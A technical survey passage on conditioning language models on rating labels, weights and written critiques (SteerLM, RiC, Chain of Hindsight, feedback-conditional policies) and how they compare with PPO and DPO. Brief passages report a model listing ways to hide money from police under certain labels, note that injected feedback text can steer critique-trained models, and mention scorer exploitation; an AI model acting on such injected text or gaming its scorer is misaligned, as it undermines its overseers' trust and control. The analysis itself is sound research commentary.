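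The new version needed a better predictor, which required better ratings. The team collected 21,362 responses and had at least three people rate each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.79 after the team clarified the guidelines and discarded about half of the ratings. According to the 2023 paper, rating single responses costs about a tenth as much as the rankings RLHF needs, but that saving looks doubtful if good ratings take this much work.

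Absolute ratings do have one advantage as labels. A model trained on them learns a scale that is meant to hold across prompts, which reward labels require. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Adding 5 to all its scores for one prompt would leave every comparison unchanged, so a score of 4 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

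SteerLM 2.0 first trains a model in the original way. That model then writes ten responses to each prompt with the desired ratings a in its input, and training adjusts it by

```
Σ (target shareᵢ − current shareᵢ) × ∇ log p_new(yᵢ | x, a)
```

The last factor is the change to the network that makes response i more probable. The target share is the fraction of the ten responses' combined probability that response i should have under Bayes' rule. To compute it, the team multiplies the predictor's probability that the response has the requested ratings by the response's probability under an ordinary fine-tuned model. They then divide this product by the response's probability under the model that generated the samples, since that model may produce some responses too often, and scale the ten results to add up to 1. The current share is the corresponding fraction under the model in training.

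Suppose there are only two samples, and they differ only in how well they fit the request. The predictor gives the first a 40% chance of having the requested ratings and the second a 10% chance. Their target shares are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, while their current shares both start at 0.5. The update makes the first sample more probable and the second less probable. If the model already matched Bayes' rule, the target and current shares would be equal and the update would be zero.

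This closes the gap but makes the method more complicated. SteerLM 2.0 samples from a model, scores the samples with a reward model and lowers the probability of those that fall short, much as GRPO does. It still has no critic, but it is no longer ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The same team trained Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with each of the main methods and the same reward model. Iterative DPO here means two rounds of DPO, the second on the model's own best and worst answers.

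| Method | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 39.6 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 1,514 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 39.1 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 1,472 |

MT-Bench uses requests with several requirements and a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. Arena Hard consists mostly of difficult coding problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick true statements over false ones, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses simpler questions and corrects for length. SteerLM 2.0 wins only on MT-Bench and scores below the plain fine-tuned model on the other three tests. The gap on Arena Hard is well within the reported error, but the gap on AlpacaEval 2.0 is about 3 points, roughly twice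 the standard error of either score.

The team also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, which inflates every method's score. The paper gives no error range for these scores, so a lead of 0.15 over PPO is weak evidence of a better method, even though response length no longer confounds the comparison.

The methods also used different amounts of data. PPO ran for 64 steps of 128 responses, about 8,200 in all, while SteerLM 2.0 sampled 200,000 responses in each of its two rounds. A longer PPO run might have done better, or it might have lost more on TruthfulQA, where PPO had already fallen furthest. NVIDIA later chose REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method.

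The paper's smaller experiments suggest that labels help most when the training responses vary in quality, because there are then more differences for the labels to mark. With the Open Assistant dataset, the original SteerLM method raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 and the Arena Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2. With the newer dataset used for the table, MT-Bench rose only from 7.96 to 8.17 and Arena Hard didn't improve. Strong language models wrote most of the newer dataset, and Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that most of its responses are already good.

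### Requests that the data cannot match

Seven ratings with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, far more than the number of responses in any of these datasets. Most combinations an operator could request therefore never appear in training. This is often harmless, because a model trained on responses with humor rated 5 and 7 can probably interpolate to 6.

Two attributes are hard to control separately when their ratings rise and fall together. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so there are almost no responses from which a model could learn what "helpful but incorrect" looks like. An operator therefore can't adjust all five rated attributes independently. Verbosity is easier to adjust separately from helpfulness, because the correlation between them is only 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the older HelpSteer data.

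Asking for the highest rating on every attribute doesn't always give the best answers. For SteerLM 2.0, the team asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because asking for 4 on everything gave worse answers. The team trained only on this combination, so the table above doesn't test how well SteerLM 2.0 can be steered.

Some combinations of ratings are impossible for a particular prompt, whatever the training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A summary that short can't be very helpful, so no response has both ratings, and the conditional probability in Bayes' rule is undefined. They argue that SteerLM's output may then be uncontrolled, but they didn't measure how often this happens or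 how bad the output is. A model might ignore one of the ratings or produce a response somewhere between the two.

In 2024, three groups proposed ways round the problem. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, stay closest to SteerLM. Their method, RiC, puts the scores from several reward models into the prompt as decimal numbers, scaled so that each has an average of zero across the data. They found that most responses in their data had middling scores and very few came near the *Pareto front*, the set of best available trade-offs, where one score can rise only if another falls. Those trade-offs are what users want, so RiC makes more examples of them:

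1. The model answers 20,000 prompts. Each request asks for the maximum on every score but one, and for a random value on the last.
2. The reward models score the answers.
3. RiC discards any answer that misses the top 30% on every score.
4. The model trains on the rest, labeled with the scores they received, together with original data that passed the same filter.

RiC also lets the user give weights that add up to 1 instead of choosing scores, and a formula converts these weights into target scores. With two rewards, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the maximum, and smaller weights set proportionally lower targets. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 set one target at the maximum and the other 60% of the way up its range. Setting the targets at 70% and 30% of the range instead gave worse results, presumably because this requests mediocre answers, which are common in the data.

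With equal weights, RiC requests the maximum on both scores, which may well be impossible. It relies on training examples close enough to such requests for the model to extrapolate sensibly, as it did in the team's tests with Llama 2 7B. By the reward models' scores, RiC reached better trade-offs than either training a separate model with PPO for each set of weights or using *rewarded soups*, a method that trains one model per reward and averages their parameters.

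RiC took 153 GPU-hours with two rounds of new samples, compared with 1,477 for five PPO models, one for each set of weights. Each PPO model took about 295 GPU-hours, so a developer who needs only one fixed trade-off would save about half the GPU-hours with RiC, rather than nine-tenths.

### Asking for a direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues changed the request itself. In directional preference alignment, the user gives a direction instead of a target, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. The model should write whatever scores highest when those numbers multiply its ratings. Here are three invented summaries of the play, rated from 0 to 100:

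| Summary | Helpfulness | Verbosity | 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 80 | 70 | 22 |
| One paragraph | 65 | 30 | 34 |
| One line | 30 | 5 | 21 |

The paragraph scores highest. A user who cares only about helpfulness would get the full page. Some response always scores highest, so every direction can be satisfied, but none of the three responses matches a request for helpfulness 80 and verbosity 5.

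Directions can also miss some compromises entirely, a limitation that *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes for weighted sums in general. Suppose the paragraph had scored only 50 for helpfulness and 40 for verbosity. It would still be a compromise between the other two that some users might want, but one of those extremes would score higher under any positive weight on helpfulness and negative weight on verbosity. A user can ask for the compromise directly by requesting specific ratings.

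To train the model, the team samples 16 responses for each prompt and direction, keeps the one with the highest weighted score, and fine-tunes on it with the direction in the prompt. Because the direction labels what the user wants and the other 15 responses are discarded, the method is closer to filtered fine-tuning than to conditional training. A SteerLM model generated the first batch of responses because an ordinary model wouldn't have produced a wide enough range.

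With Mistral-7B, a small open model, directional alignment gave more helpful answers than SteerLM or DPO at the same verbosity, as scored by the team's own reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. The team suspects that GPT-4 and the reward model score answers by different criteria.

We can't tell from that result how much impossible requests hurt SteerLM. For the comparison, the team asked SteerLM for the highest helpfulness found anywhere in the data at each level of verbosity, and many prompts may not have allowed an answer with that combination. But directional alignment also had four rounds of selecting the best of 16 answers, which alone could have put it ahead.

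### Leaving some ratings open

SteerLM's string has a value for every attribute, even those the user has no opinion about. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the user fix some ratings and leave the others open. A response loses points for each step between its rating and the requested one on a fixed attribute, and earns more points for higher ratings on the open attributes. The model first learns the labels through supervised fine-tuning, then trains with a version of DPO in which the preferred answer depends partly on the label. If the user asks for helpfulness 3, an answer rated 3 can be preferred to one rated 5.

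In principle, this lets users request exactly what they want, such as the highest safety score and as much helpfulness as that allows. The team tested it on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 grading from 1 to 10. The harmlessness test used 200 prompts designed to break a model's safety training. Curry-DPO, one of the competing methods, trains on the different objectives one after another.

| Method and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
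|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best request for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The paper's headline average of 7.69 combines the helpfulness score from the first request, the honesty score from the second and the harmlessness score from the third. No single request produces that average, and with any one of them the model does no better on average than Curry-DPO. Asking for harmlessness lowers helpfulness by three points, even though the training was supposed to keep any ratings the request left open as high as possible.

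An operator who knew what kind of prompt was coming could switch labels and get the benefit, but would need another program to recognize attacks. Asking for all three qualities at once might work better. Guo and colleagues show one example where it does. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed ways to hide money from the police. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it advised against that and suggested legal ways to manage wealth. However, the benchmark table has no results for all three together.

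### Weights in the prompt, reinforcement learning underneath

Later work has mostly kept the adjustable request and changed how the model is trained to follow it. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) both describe the request as a set of weights on several reward models. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, use a form of DPO with a separate output for each objective, and let the user weight these outputs when using the model. They report that one model improved at math, human values and tutoring together, with limited interference between them.

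MOC, the method in *One Model for All*, is the most direct successor to RiC. It puts the user's weights in the prompt, as RiC does with scores, but trains the model with PPO. The reward is the weighted sum of the individual scores, with a penalty if the average scores are too far from the weights. The penalty applies whether the averages are above or below the weights, so it can push a score down when the user has given that quality little weight.

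He and colleagues compared the methods on two pairs of objectives. The table's main measure is *hypervolume*, which for two scores is the area between the trade-offs a method achieves and a fixed poor result. A larger area means better or more varied trade-offs. The last column gives a rank correlation for each pair, where 1 means that changing the weights always shifted the balance of the scores in the right direction.

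| Method | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Separate PPO models | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00, 0.96 |

MOC's hypervolume is twice RiC's on humor and helpfulness but only about 10% larger on the other pair. The hypervolume depends on the poor result it is measured from, so doubling it doesn't mean the answers are twice as good. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that RiC had an advantage over separate PPO models, but that advantage nearly disappears here. It would probably be even smaller if the PPO models had covered eleven sets of weights, as RiC did, instead of five.

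MOC's developers attribute its lead to PPO, which directly pushes the model towards higher scores, while RiC's supervised training has no explicit step for improving the policy. If they are right, the label in the prompt is a good way to tell a model which trade-off to make, but a poor substitute for optimizing the rewards. However, the evidence comes from the developers themselves and relies on reward models instead of human judges, and PPO is best at raising that kind of score.

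## Feedback in words as the condition

With SteerLM and its successors, an operator can adjust only the qualities that the developers chose to rate. A comment such as "correct, but twice as long as it needs to be" can describe anything about an answer, and a pretrained language model already represents roughly what the words mean. The first methods to condition on feedback in words used them only to express "better" and "worse". Later methods condition on a critique, though it isn't obvious that a critique gives the model anything that a score or a string of ratings would not.

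### A worse and a better answer in one text

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, started from pairs of answers that people had compared. Their method joins the two answers in a single training text, with phrases that mark which is which. For the sky question, the text could be:

```
Why is the sky blue? A bad answer is: The sky reflects the sea. A good answer is: Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light.
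```

Once the model is trained, a program adds a positive phrase such as "Good" after a new question, and the model continues from there. Unlike a model trained with reward tokens, which gets one answer at a time, this model has the bad answer in its context while it learns to predict the good one, so it can learn how the two differ.

The training loss covers only the answers. The question and the marking phrases serve as context, because training on them interferes with the model's writing later. The paper is inconsistent about whether the first answer counts. Its formula includes the tokens of both answers, but its description of training averages the loss over the last answer alone. If only the last answer counts, the model is never trained to write a good answer without another answer before it, as it must in use. The templates put the two answers in either order, so counting both would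 train the model to do this whenever the good answer comes first. Three of the 24 example templates in the appendix also put "bad" before the preferred answer, though these may be misprints.

Because the answers are joined, the model could predict much of the second by copying the first when the two are very similar, as they are in some of the data. It would then learn little about the task. Liu and colleagues therefore hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training, which makes exact copying less reliable. They also kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text to preserve its general ability, and did the same for the competing methods.

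The base models were GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT, both open. The team hired 75 English speakers to compare replies in conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. For the conversations, the team took existing dialogues and replaced the assistant's replies with each model's own. The table shows how often the judges preferred each side, with ties making up the rest.

| Competing method | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: competitor | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: competitor |
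|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a feedback label in front | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison. It beat RLHF and the plain feedback label by similar margins, so those two methods probably performed about equally well. The base models date from 2021 and 2022, and the team ran the PPO baseline itself. With smaller models, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage appeared only as the models grew.

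The experiment is weak evidence about whether giving feedback in words helps. The team filled in the phrases from the ratings, so "a good answer is" carries no information beyond which answer people preferred. Judges compared the full method with a version that used only good and bad labels, and called 74.3% of the pairs ties. They preferred the varied phrases in 15.1% of pairs and the labels alone in 10.6%.

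Training on sequences also taught the Chain of Hindsight model to revise. When asked for a summary and then twice for a better one, it improved the summary each time, while the RLHF model, which had no comparable practice at revising, did not.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, used one answer at a time and changed the instruction instead. Their method, hindsight instruction relabeling, handles a wrong answer like this:

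1. The model receives the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", followed by a question: "I have a plum, a flute, a banana and a violin. How many fruits do I have?"
2. The model answers 3.
3. A program compares this with the known answer, 2.
4. Because the answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on the new instruction, the question and the answer 3.

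If the model had answered 2, the instruction would have stayed the same. Either way, the training example shows a model following the instruction. The method alternates between sampling new answers and training on the relabeled ones.

Training on a relabeled failure directly teaches the model only how to give wrong answers. To help the model learn more from failures, Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which compares an answer's probability given its own instruction and question with its probability given the other instruction-question pairs in the batch. This discourages the model from giving the same answer regardless of the instruction. Another term keeps the sampled answers varied, so the model doesn't settle on one kind of answer too early. The program can also relabel part of an answer, by treating the first few words as given and judging the rest.

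The team tested FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, on 12 reasoning tasks from a collection called BigBench. The average scores work out as follows:

| Training | Average over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.8 |
| PPO | 34.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on the model's correct answers | 56.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the known answers | 64.1 |
| Hindsight relabeling | 67.7 |

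Filtering is the most useful comparison because it used the same code and settings and differed only in discarding the wrong answers. About three-quarters of the lead over filtering came from three tasks. In two of them, the model has to track five or seven objects as people swap them, and filtering barely improved on the original model. That fits the idea that failures are most useful when successes are rare. The extra loss terms also matter. In the third task, naming geometric shapes, removing the term that keeps answers varied lowered the score from 90.3 to 47.2, well below filtering's 66.7.

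PPO left the model close to its original score on most of the tasks, although the team tried 16 combinations of settings on one of them. We therefore can't conclude much about reinforcement learning from this baseline.

### Conditioning on a critique

In both of these methods, the words stand for one of two labels. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces how later methods came to keep the whole critique. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had models revise their answers in response to written feedback, then trained on the revisions without the feedback. ALT, a method from 2024, kept the feedback in the model's input. Luo and colleagues then worked out the probability theory for this approach and added rounds of fresh samples. They call the result a *feedback-conditional policy*.

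They aim at the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for a reward label, but with a critique in place of the label. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a coding question, and an operator conditions the model on the critique "correct and concise".

| Answer | Base policy | Chance of earning the critique | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 5% | 80% | 63% |
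| Correct but long-winded | 35% | 5% | 28% |
| Short but wrong | 60% | 1% | 9% |

The critic rarely labels a long-winded answer concise, but the base policy produces so many long-winded answers that they still make up more than a quarter of the output.

A model needs more than Bayes' rule to learn from critiques, because a freely written critique may appear only once in the training data, whereas thousands of examples can share one reward token. The model therefore has to treat similar wordings as similar requests, and Luo and colleagues rely on its existing knowledge of language for this. They also hope that the model will combine critiques, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. After enough examples of "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong", the model might write answers that are both correct and concise,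 even though its data contains few of them.

The offline stage has three steps:

1. The base model writes eight responses to each prompt. The team drops prompts where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keeps one right and one wrong response for each of the others.
2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a critique of each response.
3. The model trains on the critique, the prompt and the response, with the loss on the response.

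In the online stage, the program draws a positive critique from a pool and puts it in front of a new prompt. The model writes four responses, and GPT-5-nano critiques each one. The model then trains on each response paired with the critique GPT-5-nano gave it, which is hindsight labeling. If the positive critique was "correct and clear" but the response was wrong, the response becomes an example of what to write when the critique is "incorrect".

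The team started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained one version on math problems and another on questions from many fields. GRPO used numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano prompt that produced the critiques.

| Training | Five math tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Critiques, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
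| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Critiques, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With a fixed dataset, keeping the bad responses and their critiques worked slightly worse than discarding the bad responses. Most of the improvement in math came from the online rounds.

After those rounds, the method effectively tied the best GRPO result. Their five-test averages differed by 0.3 points, but two of the math tests have only 30 questions each, so a single question on one of them changes the average by about 0.7 points. The result also depended on the settings. With smaller batches of prompts and only one model update per batch of fresh samples, the math average was 35.3.

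The method still used scores and correct answers, although the paper's title describes learning "without scalar rewards". GPT-5-nano was given the reference answer before it judged correctness. The team also used correctness to choose the offline examples, and numerical scores to pick the pool of positive critiques.

Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's responses higher than the critique-conditioned model's, even though the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids exploiting the scorer. That is plausible, but the score also covered qualities such as clarity and completeness, so GRPO's responses may have been easier to follow.

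### Whether words carry more than a score

Luo and colleagues argue that a single number loses information, since a response that is correct but redundant and one that is compact but full of typos might both score 0.8. This is a good argument against using a single number, but separate ratings for correctness and verbosity would also distinguish these responses. Their experiments don't show how much the wording contributed, because the researchers didn't train a model in the same way with plain "correct" and "incorrect" labels.

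The closest test used vague feedback. GPT-5-nano wrote a second set of comments in the voice of an ordinary user, such as "looks right to me" or "I'm confused". In the set-up that averaged 35.3 on math, replacing the reviewer's critiques with these comments lowered the average to 32.8. That is still 5.8 points above the base model, or about 70% of the original gain.

The reviewer's critiques weren't very specific either. GPT-5-nano was instructed to describe the response using only adjectives and adverbs, and not to mention where the response had gone wrong. The comparison is therefore between general opinions in a professional's voice and in a user's voice.

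Mixed critiques show the effect of conditioning on feedback in words more clearly. The team gave the offline model different requests on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Requested critique, in short | Accuracy | Responses containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
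| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The critique-conditioned model clearly responds to the request, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own assistant version, scored between 76% and 78% and never used code, whichever critique the team put in its prompt. But the critique-conditioned model couldn't change one quality without affecting others. Although the first three requests all asked for a correct answer, accuracy fell by almost 15 points when the request mentioned superfluous code. One likely reason is that responses with superfluous code were also wrong more often in the training data. SteerLM has the same problem with ratings that rise and fall together.

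Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of words with labels in *Introspective X Training*. They continued the pretraining of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 106 billion tokens, and put feedback in front of the math and code documents, which made up 15% of the data. In one run, the feedback was one of five quality labels, from "low" to "high". In another, it was a critique of one or two sentences. The same judge model wrote both. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks.

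| Training | Tested with quality labels | Tested with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| The same kind of feedback as in the test | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Cui and colleagues report that critiques led labels by 2.6 points. But a model that had never trained on feedback also scored 2.8 points higher when the test prompts contained critiques instead of labels. Compared with that model on the same type of prompt, training on labels added 6.3 points and training on critiques added 6.1. The lead may therefore come mainly from critiques being better prompts.

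Nearly all of the 2.6-point average lead also came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model trained on critiques scored 18.3 points higher there than the one trained on labels, but 5.1 points lower on the harder MATH benchmark. Without GSM8K, the average lead would be 0.4 points.

There is little evidence that models learn more from words than from labels. But words let the operator make requests more flexibly, which may be reason enough to use them when the scoring model writes a critique anyway.

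### Wrong critiques and unfamiliar requests

Luo and colleagues require only that the feedback not be deceptive, and they didn't train a model on deliberately wrong critiques. Bayes' rule gives some idea of what such training would do. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right and that the model learns each critic's habits perfectly.

| Critic | Right answers after asking for praise | After a second round |
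|---|---|---|
| Praises 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 66% | 90% |
| Praises right and wrong answers equally often | 30% | 30% |
| Praises wrong answers twice as often as right ones | 18% | 10% |

A careless critic slows the model's progress. With an uninformative critic, asking the model for praised answers doesn't make right answers more likely, and a critic that is fooled by convincing mistakes makes the model worse. The second column assumes that the model trains only on its newest answers and that the critic's habits don't change, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. The critic's mistakes also do more damage on hard problems. If only 5% of the model's answers are right, just 19% of the answers the first critic praises are right.

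Critiques can also be accurate but judge the wrong qualities. Cui and colleagues used the same general criteria for all documents, such as writing style and educational value, even when the document was code. In a run on code alone, the model trained with critiques scored 47.5% on one programming benchmark, compared with 49.6% for ordinary training. They attribute the lower score to the criteria, which ignore whether a program works. But critiques raised the score on another programming benchmark from 35.7% to 45.9%, so this explanation remains a guess.

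Even accurate critiques can cause problems when a model is repeatedly trained on critiques of its own answers. When Luo and colleagues allowed requests for concise answers, the model's responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable. They suspect that short answers received comments about being concise, and that training on those comments made the next answers even shorter. After they removed every request related to length, responses grew steadily longer.

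Coarse critiques did much more harm when the model was trained to write them. In critique fine-tuning, the model reads a question and an answer and learns to produce the critique. Earlier work found that this helps when the critiques are detailed. With the coarse critiques used here, the math average fell from the base model's 27.0 to 9.1.

A request can also be unlike anything in the training data, and the model then has to extrapolate, as it does with a numerical reward that no response earned. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, because they drew their positive requests at test time from the same pool they had used in training. Cui and colleagues showed a language model typical critiques from the training data and had it write new ones for each subject. Their results suggest that new wording in a familiar style works. Neither experiment asked for a quality that the training critiques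 had never mentioned.

Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. A feedback-conditional policy is trained to produce responses that fit the critique it is given, so the model that scored 17.1% after "incoherent and incomplete" was doing what it was trained to do. The warning matters more when a critique comments on a draft, because a model that accepts a false comment may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who can insert text into that feedback can also steer the model. The survey recommends training dedicated critics, which have generally done better than models that judge their own work, and notes that nobody has proved when verbal feedback improves a policy.

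### From requests to revisions

The most informative critiques are often useless as requests. "A flute isn't a fruit" would help a model that has just counted three fruits, but nobody can write that comment before seeing the answer. Conditional training uses the comment as a label on the answer 3, so the model learns which answer gets that comment, though an operator would never request such an answer.

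*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes feedback-conditional policies, which treat feedback as a goal, from its own approach, which treats feedback as information about whether an attempt reached the goal. The paper also points out that the conditional methods don't use feedback to identify which part of a failed attempt caused the failure.

Several newer methods therefore show the model the critique after it has written a draft. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes an answer, a judge comments on it, and the model writes a second answer with the comment in its prompt. Training then teaches the model to make the improvement without the comment, so the finished model needs no feedback in its input. In the fruit example, the model would correct its answer to 2 after reading about the flute, and then learn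 to answer 2 from the question alone. The method also applies GRPO to the second answers, so that the model gets better at using comments during training.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains on revised answers, and offers another option in which the model learns to predict the critique. A critique can identify specific mistakes, so the model can learn from it even when an attempt fails. The prediction task is added to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the developer can choose its weight. This differs from critique fine-tuning, which did badly when Luo and colleagues tried it on coarse comments.

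*More Than a Score* (2026), which applies verbal feedback to recommendation systems, describes other recent methods that combine critiques with numerical rewards and use successful revisions to guide the model. These methods still use the scores that Luo and colleagues set out to replace, and use the critiques to find better answers to train on.

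## How label-conditioned models compare with reward-optimized ones

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Lu and colleagues found that Quark beat PPO, NVIDIA's tests of SteerLM 2.0 against PPO and DPO gave mixed results, and the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues tied with GRPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that Chain of Hindsight substantially outperforms RLHF. Even honest comparisons of this kind can favor the new method, because its inventors know how to tune it, they usually have to build the rival themselves, and PPO has many settings that can ruin a run. Conditional training did worse in tests by two teams with no stake in it.

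### The AlpacaFarm test

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a test bed for methods that learn from comparisons between two answers. Every method started from the same LLaMA 7B model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. That model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and an annotator chose the better one. Methods that need fresh prompts got another 20,000 instructions.

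To save money, the team simulated most of the annotators with 13 prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model called Davinci003. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. For training, the team also flipped a quarter of the choices at random to mimic human inconsistency. Each model's score was the share of 805 instructions on which the judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's.

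Two of the tested methods use labels. Binary reward conditioning trains in a single offline pass, with a positive token before each preferred answer and a negative token before each rejected one. Quark ran for 390 rounds, and in each round a reward model fitted to the comparisons scored new samples. Expert iteration, one of the comparison methods, fine-tunes on the answers that best-of-n selects.

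| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback and judges | Win rate, human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested |

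Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so Quark's is statistically indistinguishable from the starting model's and clearly below PPO's. Binary reward conditioning scores 4.3 points below the starting model, a little under two standard errors of the difference, so it may or may not have made the model worse.

The second column shows the results with human judges. The team paid crowdworkers to compare answers, retrained some of the methods on their choices and had people judge the results. Human and simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 across eleven systems, and at 0.94 for only the models the team trained. But the team left both label methods out of the human round because they had done badly in simulation, so the evidence that people would also rank them last is indirect. Gains in simulation also don't always carry over to human judgments. The PPO model trained on simulated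 feedback won only 43% of the time with human judges, about the same as the starting model.

Some of PPO's lead also came from its longer answers, which both the human and the simulated judges preferred. Answers averaged 278 characters for the starting model, 570 for best-of-16 and apparently 637 for PPO.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a separate reward model may be important, since the methods that trained directly on the comparisons did badly. Their table only partly supports this, because DPO tied with PPO without a separate reward model, while Quark had one and showed no improvement. They also note that expert iteration performs worse than best-of-n even though it trains on best-of-n's answers. Copying good answers evidently doesn't transfer all of the improvement, which may be why more complicated algorithms like PPO are useful.

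AlpacaFarm's version of Quark also differed from the original in that it emptied the pool of samples before each round, to save compute, and trained only on the top band. As in Lu and colleagues' own runs on the best quantile, the token then carries no information about quality, so the method is close to repeated filtering with a KL penalty. In preliminary trials, training on all the bands worked less well. Those trials are AlpacaFarm's only evidence about looped conditioning as Lu and colleagues designed it.

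### Other comparisons

The second outside test comes from *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method of the same name that learns from answers marked only as desirable or undesirable. The paper first compares four existing methods on seven models with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters: single-pass conditional training with a good or bad token, DPO, an offline version of PPO, and SLiC, which widens the probability gap between preferred and rejected answers up to a fixed margin. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against answers from the dataset, many of them written by people.

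DPO and offline PPO matched or beat conditional training and SLiC at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Only the two largest LLaMA models trained with DPO or offline PPO matched the dataset's answers.

The most informative result about labels comes from offline PPO, which used a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. These rewards carry the same information as a good or bad token, and the method drew no new samples, yet it did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Conditional training's disadvantage in this test must therefore come from how it uses that information. One possible reason is that PPO and DPO directly lower the probability of bad answers, while conditional training raises their probability after the bad token and relies on the model to distinguish the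 two tokens.

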